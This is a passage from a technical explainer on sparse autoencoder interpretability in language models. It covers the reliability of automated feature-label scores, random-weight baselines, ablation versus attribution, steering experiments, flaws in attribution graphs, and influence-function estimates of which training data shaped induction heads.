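- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
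- **Wording:** the original label and three paraphrases

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. The dictionaries were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep an average of 160 active features per token over a batch.

The main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

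Suppose the features' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and each feature's scores vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.10. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is then $0.0025/(0.0025+0.01)=0.2$, so most of the difference between two features' scores is noise. By the usual convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of 0.75 or higher is good. Estimates can be slightly negative when the differences between features are no larger than noise would produce.

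The first value in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

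Every score was unreliable when the corpus or the sample drawn from it changed. Changing the explainer had less effect, and rewording the label hardly affected simulation or detection scores.

Reliability can be low even when the label stays nearly the same. For feature 2208 of Pythia, all five draws led to similar labels about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 each time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. That variation came from the texts used for scoring.

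Label similarity is also a poor warning sign. The researchers turned labels into vectors and compared them by cosine similarity. The average similarity between labels from different corpora was 0.84 in one model and 0.82 in the other, but the four labels for feature 4081 had a similarity of 0.81 even though they have no obvious concept in common.

The ICC values for simulation and purity may make the effect of chance look larger than it is. The average simulation score over 239 Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If each feature's examples were drawn independently, differences between draws should nearly cancel out in an average over so many features. The five draws also ranked in the same order by average score on Apertus, where the averages ran from −0.13 to 0.46, and purity shows a similar pattern. Something common to all features, perhaps a random seed that picked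 the same ranks for each, probably caused part of this variation.

Detection averages hardly moved between draws, so this problem does not affect them. Their low ICC has a simpler cause: the test is short. With ten activating texts and ten others, one changed decision moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features. Averaging over $m$ draws would help. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is

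$$R_m = \frac{m\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}.$$

Starting from 0.178 and 0.071, it takes five draws on Pythia and 14 on Apertus to reach 0.5.

Fuzzing did badly even when only the wording changed, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. But this advice may apply more to their version of the test than to fuzzing in general, because their average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above guessing, while Paulo and colleagues' medians were around 0.76.

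### Which features come out on top

Researchers often use scores to choose the most interpretable features. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared the top $k$ features under two conditions. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets, their Jaccard similarity is the number of features in both divided by the number in either. Two random sets from $N$ features have a similarity of about $k/(2N-k)$, and dividing by this value gives the lift:

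$$J_k = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}, \qquad \mathrm{lift}_k = J_k\,\frac{2N-k}{k}.$$

Chance would produce a lift of 1. With 190 features and $k=10$, two lists that share one feature have a similarity of 1/19 and a lift of 1.9, and identical lists have a lift of 37.

For detection, the top-ten lift between draws was 2.1 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, so few or none of the ten best features in one draw would be in the top ten of another. The lift between corpora was higher, at 4.3 on Pythia and 9.2 on Apertus. The lift between original and paraphrased labels was about 43 on both models.

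Changing the corpus, unlike drawing a new sample from the same corpus, may reveal something true about the feature. For example, a feature for assembly code should score differently on Wikipedia and GitHub. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but argue that it cannot explain the difference between the Pile and C4, which they describe as two collections of general web text. For simulation, they report a top-ten lift of 0.68 between the two, which is below chance, and attribute it to sampling noise.

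Two problems weaken this argument. The main text reports 0.68 for the Pile and C4 in both models, but in the detailed results 0.68 is the average over all pairs of corpora in Pythia, with an interval from 0 to 2.63, and the average in Apertus is 0.97. The Pile and C4 also differ in content, since the Pile is not only web text. Noise is still a likely explanation, because scores were just as unreliable between samples drawn from the Pile alone.

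### Pipeline and architecture

These results affect claims that one type of SAE is more interpretable than another. Van der Ben and colleagues divided the variance in scores between the four choices above and the type of dictionary, comparing BatchTopK with two others. The type of dictionary accounted for 0% to 3% of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and for 15% in detection on Apertus. The paper's main text and detailed results give slightly different percentages, but in both, the four choices together account for far more of the variance than the type of dictionary. The largest difference between two types of dictionary was 0.44 standard deviations, and which type did better depended on the score used.

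The searches covered only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each corpus. Larger searches and longer tests could give more stable results. The study also used only one layer of each model and one scorer. It tested whether scores stay the same (reliability), not whether they measure interpretability (validity), and a score can be reliable without being valid.

### Random baselines for sparse dictionaries

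The random directions in the BERT study have counterparts in research on sparse dictionaries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries in which part of each feature stayed at or near its random starting value. They compared these with fully trained ones on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Dictionary | What training could change | Explained variance | Label score | Probing | Editing |
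|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, and decoder vectors within a cosine of 0.8 of their start | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | The encoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Activation thresholds and the decoder | 0.48 | About 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The label score measures how accurately GPT-4o mini can use a feature's label to tell 50 texts that activate the feature from 50 others. Probing measures how well the best single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. Editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

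Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures cannot show that a dictionary has found meaningful features. But the soft-frozen dictionary, which comes closest to the trained one, is not very random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still align a vector with a useful direction far better than chance would. The dictionary's encoder is also unconstrained, and it determines which texts activate a feature.

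For labels from top-activating sequences, the frozen encoder is the fairer test, because each feature responds to a random pattern and training adjusts only the threshold. Most of its features had poor labels, but nearly a third had labels that scored above 0.7, so a score of 0.75 is weak evidence that training found anything. The claim that the baselines match trained dictionaries is too strong, since trained dictionaries did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

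Shi and colleagues mention a test that more clearly separates dictionaries with a frozen decoder from trained ones. In this test, researchers change only a few features to try to control how a model works out who receives something in a sentence. The dictionaries with a frozen decoder did much worse.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features either. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions far more common than others. Three of four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions while explaining 71% of the variance, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that in real models, when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged even though the decoder vectors from separate runs are hardly more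 alike than random ones.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. An explainer then labelled 100 features from each SAE. In the larger models, fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and random versions. When they instead gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, scores fell to near chance.

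A model with random weights has learned nothing, but it still processes the same word in similar ways each time. An SAE can therefore find features for particular words, and labels such as "the word 'stop'" will correctly predict where they fire. Heap and colleagues checked this with the entropy of each feature's activations over tokens,

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w,$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $w$ in its top examples. A feature that fires on one word has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. The trained models therefore had more complex features, which the fuzzing score failed to register.

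Other experiments have found clearer differences. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which label scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones, and other work in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in untrained ones. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted Heap and colleagues' result but attributed it partly to the labelling process. The result means that a high score shows only that a label predicts where a feature fires, which can be true even if the model never learned the concept. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

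### A stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating an evaluation several times with only one choice changed before comparing any scores. They recommend changing the random draw by default, because this is the cheapest. An average ICC below 0.5 means that the scores are unreliable, and a lift below 2 means that the choice of top features is close to chance. Their own five draws on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours. They also list what a study should report:

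- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how they were chosen
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

This list should also include the scorer, the sequence length and the number of test texts, since each can change a score. Comparing the results with those from a frozen encoder would show how high labels score when the features respond to random patterns.

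None of this directly tests whether a label holds outside its corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues wrote a new label for each corpus and scored it on the same corpus. A stricter test would be to write the label from one corpus and score it on another. The Pile label for feature 7223, "bacterial species", would probably fail on GitHub code, and researchers could use the texts about computer viruses to broaden it.

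## Are the most active features the ones that determine the output?

The most active features are often not the ones that determine the output. A feature's activation measures how much the feature adds to the model's internal state, and later layers may make little use of that addition. To find out which features determine an output, researchers have to remove features and measure how the output changes, or estimate that change.

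### Ablation and attribution

Both methods start from a number that describes the output, usually a difference between two logits. For a question whose answer is Sacramento, it could be

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Sacramento}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Albany}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activity at the layer the dictionary reads. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, runs the rest of the model again and measures how far $F$ falls:

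$$E_i = F(\mathbf{x}) - F(\mathbf{x}-f_i\mathbf{v}_i).$$

The formula subtracts the feature's contribution from $\mathbf{x}$ itself rather than from the dictionary's reconstruction of $\mathbf{x}$. This keeps the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so the dictionary's errors don't add to the measured effect.

Ablation needs a separate run for every active feature at every token. With 300 active features per token, a prompt of 15 tokens would take 4,500 runs. Attribution estimates all these effects from one ordinary run and one backward pass, which computes the gradient $\nabla F$, the rate at which $F$ changes with each entry of $\mathbf{x}$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

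$$A_i = f_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\nabla F).$$

The dot product is the change in $F$ per unit of the feature's activation. An invented example shows how it can reverse a ranking.

| Feature | Activation $f_i$ | Change in $F$ per unit | Attribution $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| California | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The punctuation feature is five times as active but has a fifth of the effect.

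Attribution equals the ablation effect only if $F$ changes linearly as the activation falls to zero. Suppose $F$ rises with a feature's activation up to 1 and then stays level. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though ablating the feature would lower $F$.

### Sadness and Sacramento

Templeton and colleagues compared the three measures in Claude 3 Sonnet. For one prompt, "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", they compared the logits of "sad" and "happy". Attribution and ablation both ranked the same two features highest, one for a wish to be alone and one for sadness. The sadness feature was already active on "John feels", which suggests that the model had partly inferred John's mood by its middle layer.

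Ranking by average activation gave a less useful list. Several of the top features fired on the start-of-sequence token. Without those, the feature for the wish to be alone still ranked first, followed by one for "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and one for the word "alone". The sadness feature was not among the top three.

Another prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", required several steps of inference. The five features with the largest ablation effects on "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These correspond closely to the steps a person might take to reach the answer. When features were ranked by activation, the Lakers feature was 70th, the California feature was 97th, and the Los Angeles feature, which responds to things like the city's telephone area codes,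 was 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

To check that these features were not just related to basketball, Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features had the largest effects on the output "Boston", followed by features for rivalries and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as they should, since the state doesn't matter here.

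Templeton and colleagues describe the Sacramento example as "somewhat cherry-picked", partly because of the choice of comparison token. A feature that promotes city names in general raises the logits of both Sacramento and Albany, so it largely cancels out of $F$. With other comparison tokens, the method sometimes picked out broad features for trivia questions or places, which may steer the model towards naming some city. On some other prompts, the leading features described only the input or the output, not the steps in between. Templeton and colleagues suspect that most of the computation there happened before or after the one layer they studied.

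### What activation does predict

Activation is a reasonable guide to how much a feature affects the output as a whole. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 ablations of single features in Pythia-410M. Activation size had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the change in the entire next-token distribution, while attribution size had a correlation of 0.987 with the size of the effect on a chosen output. A feature can therefore change many predictions while hardly affecting the one a researcher cares about.

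Equally active features can differ in how much they affect the output. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablating single-token features changed the scores of the tested tokens, while ablating equally active control features left them practically unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tested features linked to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Ablating these features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and architecture, and the effect was larger than that of ablating equally large sets of other features with similar activation frequency and strength.

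The gap between active and influential features may widen in larger dictionaries. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The number of features that fired regularly grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number with an attribution above a fixed threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. Feature splitting could explain part of this difference, because when one influential feature splits into several, each may fall below the threshold even if their combined effect is the same.

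### Why activations cannot settle the question

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that even a better statistic can't, in general, recover a feature's effect from activations alone. In its simplest example, two internal values are equal on every natural prompt, but the output depends only on the second. A linear fit of the output to the first value has a slope of 1, even though changing the first value alone has no effect on the output.

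The general argument has four steps:

1. Record the model's activity $\mathbf{x}$ and the output $F(\mathbf{x})$ on $n$ prompts. The differences between the recorded vectors span at most $n-1$ dimensions.
2. Take a vector $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ at right angles to all these differences, and imagine another model whose output is $F(\mathbf{x})+\boldsymbol{\zeta}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_1)$, where $\mathbf{x}_1$ is one of the recorded vectors.
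3. The added term is zero on every recorded prompt. The two models therefore have identical activations and outputs there, and every correlation, average or ranking computed from them is the same.
4. Now add a steering vector $\mathbf{u}$ to the activity. The two models' responses differ by $\mathbf{u}\cdot\boldsymbol{\zeta}$. Unless $\mathbf{u}$ lies entirely within the span of the recorded differences, some choice of $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ makes this any number at all.

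So no score computed from the recorded data, including a top-activation ranking, can guarantee the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect. A gradient avoids this problem because it comes from the model's computation, including in directions the prompts didn't cover.

The argument is strongest for small sets of similar prompts. In the experiments, each group had at most eleven prompts with the same answer and length, so the differences between them spanned at most ten dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside those dimensions. A larger, more varied set of prompts would leave fewer directions unexplored. The result doesn't show that correlations are always misleading, so it matters how often they fail in practice.

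Guo and colleagues measured this in four models, each with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at one layer, on tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple addition. For each ablation, they compared the gradient's prediction with that of a linear probe, which fits the output to the feature's activity at the last token. The table shows how often each method predicted the correct sign, counting only ablations that had an effect.

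| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe scores worse than a coin toss, partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token, even if it fires earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the ablations had a clear effect according to the gradient and practically none according to the probe. The probe also got the size of effects wrong. For steering, its slope was typically 22 to 36 times the gradient's.

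In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical measure computed from activations and outputs ranked 39 features by their importance for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, although it changed the model's activity four times as much as ablating the 23rd. Ablating the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, which means that feature was lowering the probability of the correct answer. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

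The aggregate results are better evidence. In 28 comparisons across the four models, attribution identified the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, the importance measure three times and the probe once. These comparisons moved each feature by its maximum observed activation. When features were moved five times as far, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most of them. Steering demonstrations often move features that far, including the one that made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so attribution does not reliably predict their results.

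*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several tasks and steering methods, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal for steering. Guo and colleagues still recommend such scores for finding candidates. The search for the "toxic persona" feature used changes in activation this way, to shortlist features for steering.

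### Input features and output features

Some features mainly detect a pattern in the text, while others mainly promote particular next tokens. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines a score for each role. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes most, according to the logit lens.

The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures whether the feature really promotes them. It comes from steering the model strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and finding the promoted token that ranks highest in the model's predictions. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

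$$P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,$$

and the output score is the increase in $P$ due to steering. Gemma 2 has 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any well-ranked token. The score is then almost the same as the gain in probability.

In Gemma 2, feature 9508 in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, feature 8827 in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promotes "hair", and steering it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. It promotes none of the tokens that activate it most, so a label based only on those activating tokens could easily miss its effect.

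Few of the 6,800 features sampled from two sizes of Gemma 2 scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. For example, the "primary" feature influences the next word because later layers turn "primary" into a prediction of "school". The score doesn't reflect this because it counts only the tokens that the feature promotes directly.

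Filtering out features with low output scores improved steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, but this compares their results with previously published scores. In their own runs on Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2 times as high). Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

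### Describing features by what they do

If a feature both responds to input and affects the output, its label should cover both roles. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature whose top-activating texts are about business and competition, but which promotes words about war. Together, the texts and the promoted words suggest that the feature represents phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a label that neither would have been enough to reach alone.

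They compared labels from top-activating texts with labels from two kinds of output evidence. One was the list of tokens that the decoder vector promotes or suppresses. The other came from amplifying the feature on 32 random passages and recording which logits changed most. They tested each label in two ways:

- **Input test:** A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passes if the average activation is higher on the first five.
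- **Output test:** A judge reads three sets of texts, one written while the researchers amplified this feature and the others while they amplified random features. The label passes if the judge matches it to the right set.

Labels from top-activating texts generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test. For features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, these labels passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for labels from promoted tokens and 33% for guessing. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence worked best, scoring 6 to 10 percentage points higher than the best single method on both tests.

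Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the input and output labels of 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, as with the trade-war feature. For another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For the remaining 13, the labels had no clear connection. So even labels that pass their tests often describe only one side of a feature.

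Output evidence can also help when a corpus search finds no examples that activate a feature. The researchers took 1,850 features listed as dead and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Most of the successes needed only a start-of-sequence token and one other token. Such activations show that a feature can fire, but not that it has a clear meaning in ordinary text.

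Labels based on the tokens a feature promotes can only describe what the model's vocabulary can express. A feature that tracks position in a list, for example, may not promote any particular words.

### One feature, two voices

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering the feature at one strength and seeing whether the output fits the label. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* shows that the result can depend on the strength. Feature 26221 of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because its strongest examples were answers that begin with disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The study added the feature's direction at different strengths while the model answered eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each.

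| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Adding more of the feature made the disclaimers rarer, and at +500 the model produced contemplative lines such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". If the label were complete, the disclaimers should have stayed as common or become more common.

Much of this text was damaged, though. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check, which looks for very short outputs and immediate repetition, flagged none of them. A strength of 500 is large, about a third of the typical length of the model's residual vector at that layer.

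The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where feature 3997 had a similar label. Steering with it at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%. By the study's measures, this text was nearly as coherent as normal. But a negative strength subtracts the feature's direction, so the "we" voice might be what Gemma tends to write when the disclaimer feature is weaker, rather than something the feature itself represents.

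It is also unclear how common such switches are. Another feature seemed to show one at +1,000, but 89% of its outputs there were word loops or nonsense. The study screened the top 50 features in Qwen's ranking and found no other convincing case. However, Qwen's text had usually broken down by the time its style changed, so the screen could easily have missed some. The labels also came from the study's own pools of responses. Searching a large corpus might have turned up examples of the contemplative voice and led to a broader label from the start.

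A separate experiment in the study shows a weakness in testing features one at a time. Subtracting any one of three features at a strength of 500 left Qwen's recipes and repair instructions intact. Subtracting all three together produced some recipes with the normal layout but with codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of real quantities. This failure occurred in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the study used random directions that changed the activity by a similar amount, and none of 360 with five other sets of three features. When features can substitute for one another like this, ablating any one of them may have little effect even if the group is essential.

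### Where attribution goes wrong

The agreement between attribution and ablation varies from study to study. Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 on their prompts. Sarkar and Deka found 0.84 with activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input, but only 0.36 when they set features to zero. Attribution is therefore best used to choose which features to ablate. Ablating the top 50 takes 50 runs, far fewer than ablating them all.

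Circuit graphs rely on attribution much more heavily, because they use it for every arrow between features as well as for the final output. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the change in the input to $t$ per unit of that activation. To make these effects add up exactly, the method keeps the model's attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt. It therefore misses any influence a feature has on where the model attends. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph gives the word "National" almost no role. Ameisen and colleagues think it matters mainly by directing attention. They check their graphs by changing features in the model itself, and found that the results generally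 agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

The graphs also include only features that were active before any intervention. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, shows why this is a problem for TopK dictionaries. Suppose a dictionary keeps its two largest encoder values, and three features have values of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. The first two are active. If ablating a feature in the previous layer lowers the second value by 0.2, an attribution graph predicts that the second feature's activation will fall from 3.1 to 2.9. But 2.9 is now only the third-largest value, so the second feature's activation falls to zero and the third feature's rises from zero to 3.0.

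In five public pairs of TopK dictionaries for neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, ablating one feature changed the set of active features in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a feature's activation by only a tenth changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases. When the set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

The standard graph therefore predicts the next layer's features poorly. For the pair Li studied most closely, the median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted encoder values reduced it to 12%. A dictionary with a plain ReLU has no such jumps, and the standard graph's error for it was 7.5%. JumpReLU features jump from zero to their threshold, so they may have a similar problem.

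Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the output. In a subject–verb agreement test, Li put each graph's predicted activations back into the model. The corrected graph had an average error of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the dictionary's reconstruction changes more than the model's actual activity does, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Many of the swaps therefore reflect the dictionary's cutoff more than anything the model does. This is a reason to doubt claims about which later features an ablation turns on or off, but it doesn't affect attributions from a single dictionary to the output, such as those for the Sacramento prompt, because they don't involve a second dictionary.

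### When to rank by activation

Attribution requires choosing an output to explain, and often there is no obvious choice. To find out which concepts had their own features, Templeton and colleagues gave the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. A language model then labelled each feature, and a person judged whether any of the labels specifically indicated the concept. Almost any word could follow "Feynman", so the logit of the next word would be little evidence of whether the model represents him.

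Activation is also the better measure when a model represents a concept without using it. For example, a model may represent California while it names the Lakers' rival. Attribution to "Boston" would correctly rank the California feature low, but someone who wants to know what the model has inferred from the prompt would still want to see it. Attribution to the next token can also miss a feature that affects the output only several sentences later.

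## Did the retrieved training sequences cause the feature to form?

A feature's top-activating sequences did not necessarily cause it to form, even if they come from the model's own pretraining data rather than a public substitute. The search runs the finished model on text, so it finds the sequences that activate the feature now. To learn which texts shaped the feature, researchers have to retrain the model on different data or estimate what retraining would do.

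A text can activate a feature without having shaped it. An article published after training ended can strongly activate the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and artificial prompts like those of Cardoso and colleagues can too, even though such odd strings are very unlikely to have occurred in training. Conversely, a textbook chapter on suspension bridges might help a model learn about the Golden Gate Bridge but activate the finished feature weakly, because it mentions the bridge only once.

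### Influence functions

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the trained model. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, set out the standard derivation. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $z$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $N$ training examples. Adding $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ to that average moves the minimum. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum, so for a small $\epsilon$ the parameters change by about

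$$\Delta\theta = -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The Hessian describes how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from the minimum. If $\phi(\theta)$ is the quantity of interest, such as a feature's activation on a test sentence, the influence of $z$ is its rate of change:

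$$I(z,\phi) = -\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A positive influence means that more weight on $z$ would raise $\phi$. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$.

A hypothetical unit with one weight shows how influence differs from activation. Its activation on a text is $wx$, where $x$ measures how much of some pattern the text contains, and its loss is $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, where $y$ is a target. After training on 100 texts, $w=1$ and $H=4$. We are interested in the unit's activation on a new text with $x=1$.

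| Training text | $x$ | Target $y$ | Activation | Gradient of the loss | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 |

Text A activates the unit ten times as strongly as text B does, but removing A from the training data would leave the weight unchanged because the unit fits A exactly. Removing B would lower the activation on the new text by about 0.005.

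A language model's Hessian is far too large to compute. A single weight matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 has 4.2 million entries, so its Hessian would have about 17.6 trillion. Chen and colleagues use EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's Hessian from two much smaller matrices. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a convex loss, which is not true of language models. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that influence estimates can disagree with the results of retraining and can depend on network depth, batch size and data order. Influence scores therefore need to be checked by retraining.

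### Removing and repeating influential data

Chen and colleagues ran this test on two kinds of attention heads, which are the parallel units inside an attention module. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, the head raises the score of "B".

Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA) changes the influence formula by restricting the gradients and the Hessian to the weights of one unit and using a test of that unit as $\phi$. For an induction head, the test measures how much the head promotes the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. For a previous-token head, it measures the head's average attention to the preceding token.

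The researchers trained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and scored all the training data from the period when each head formed. For the smallest model's induction head, this meant 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999. They then retrained the models, either ignoring the gradients of the most influential samples or inserting extra copies of them. They intervened on at most about 10% of the samples.

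Removing influential samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads.

The most influential samples for induction heads were highly repetitive. They included XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX documents, lists of coordinates, and meaningless text such as "AczgAczgAczg". Control samples matched for repeated two- and three-token runs, among other properties, helped less, so repetition alone did not explain the influence of the original samples.

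However, no small set of sequences was responsible for the heads. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, but models trained with and without the interventions eventually reached similar scores. The induction head in the 14-million-parameter model still grew noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in the window. Influential samples from other stages of training also worked better than random ones when they replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500. The kind of text mattered more than the particular sequences, and it mainly affected how quickly the head formed.

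To test whether the structure was enough, Chen and colleagues had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential samples and write programs to generate new text with those patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the training window by 10% to 16% in the four models, so text from outside the original training data could speed up the formation of the head. In the largest model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558 with patterns found using the smallest model, but only to 0.521 with patterns found using the largest.

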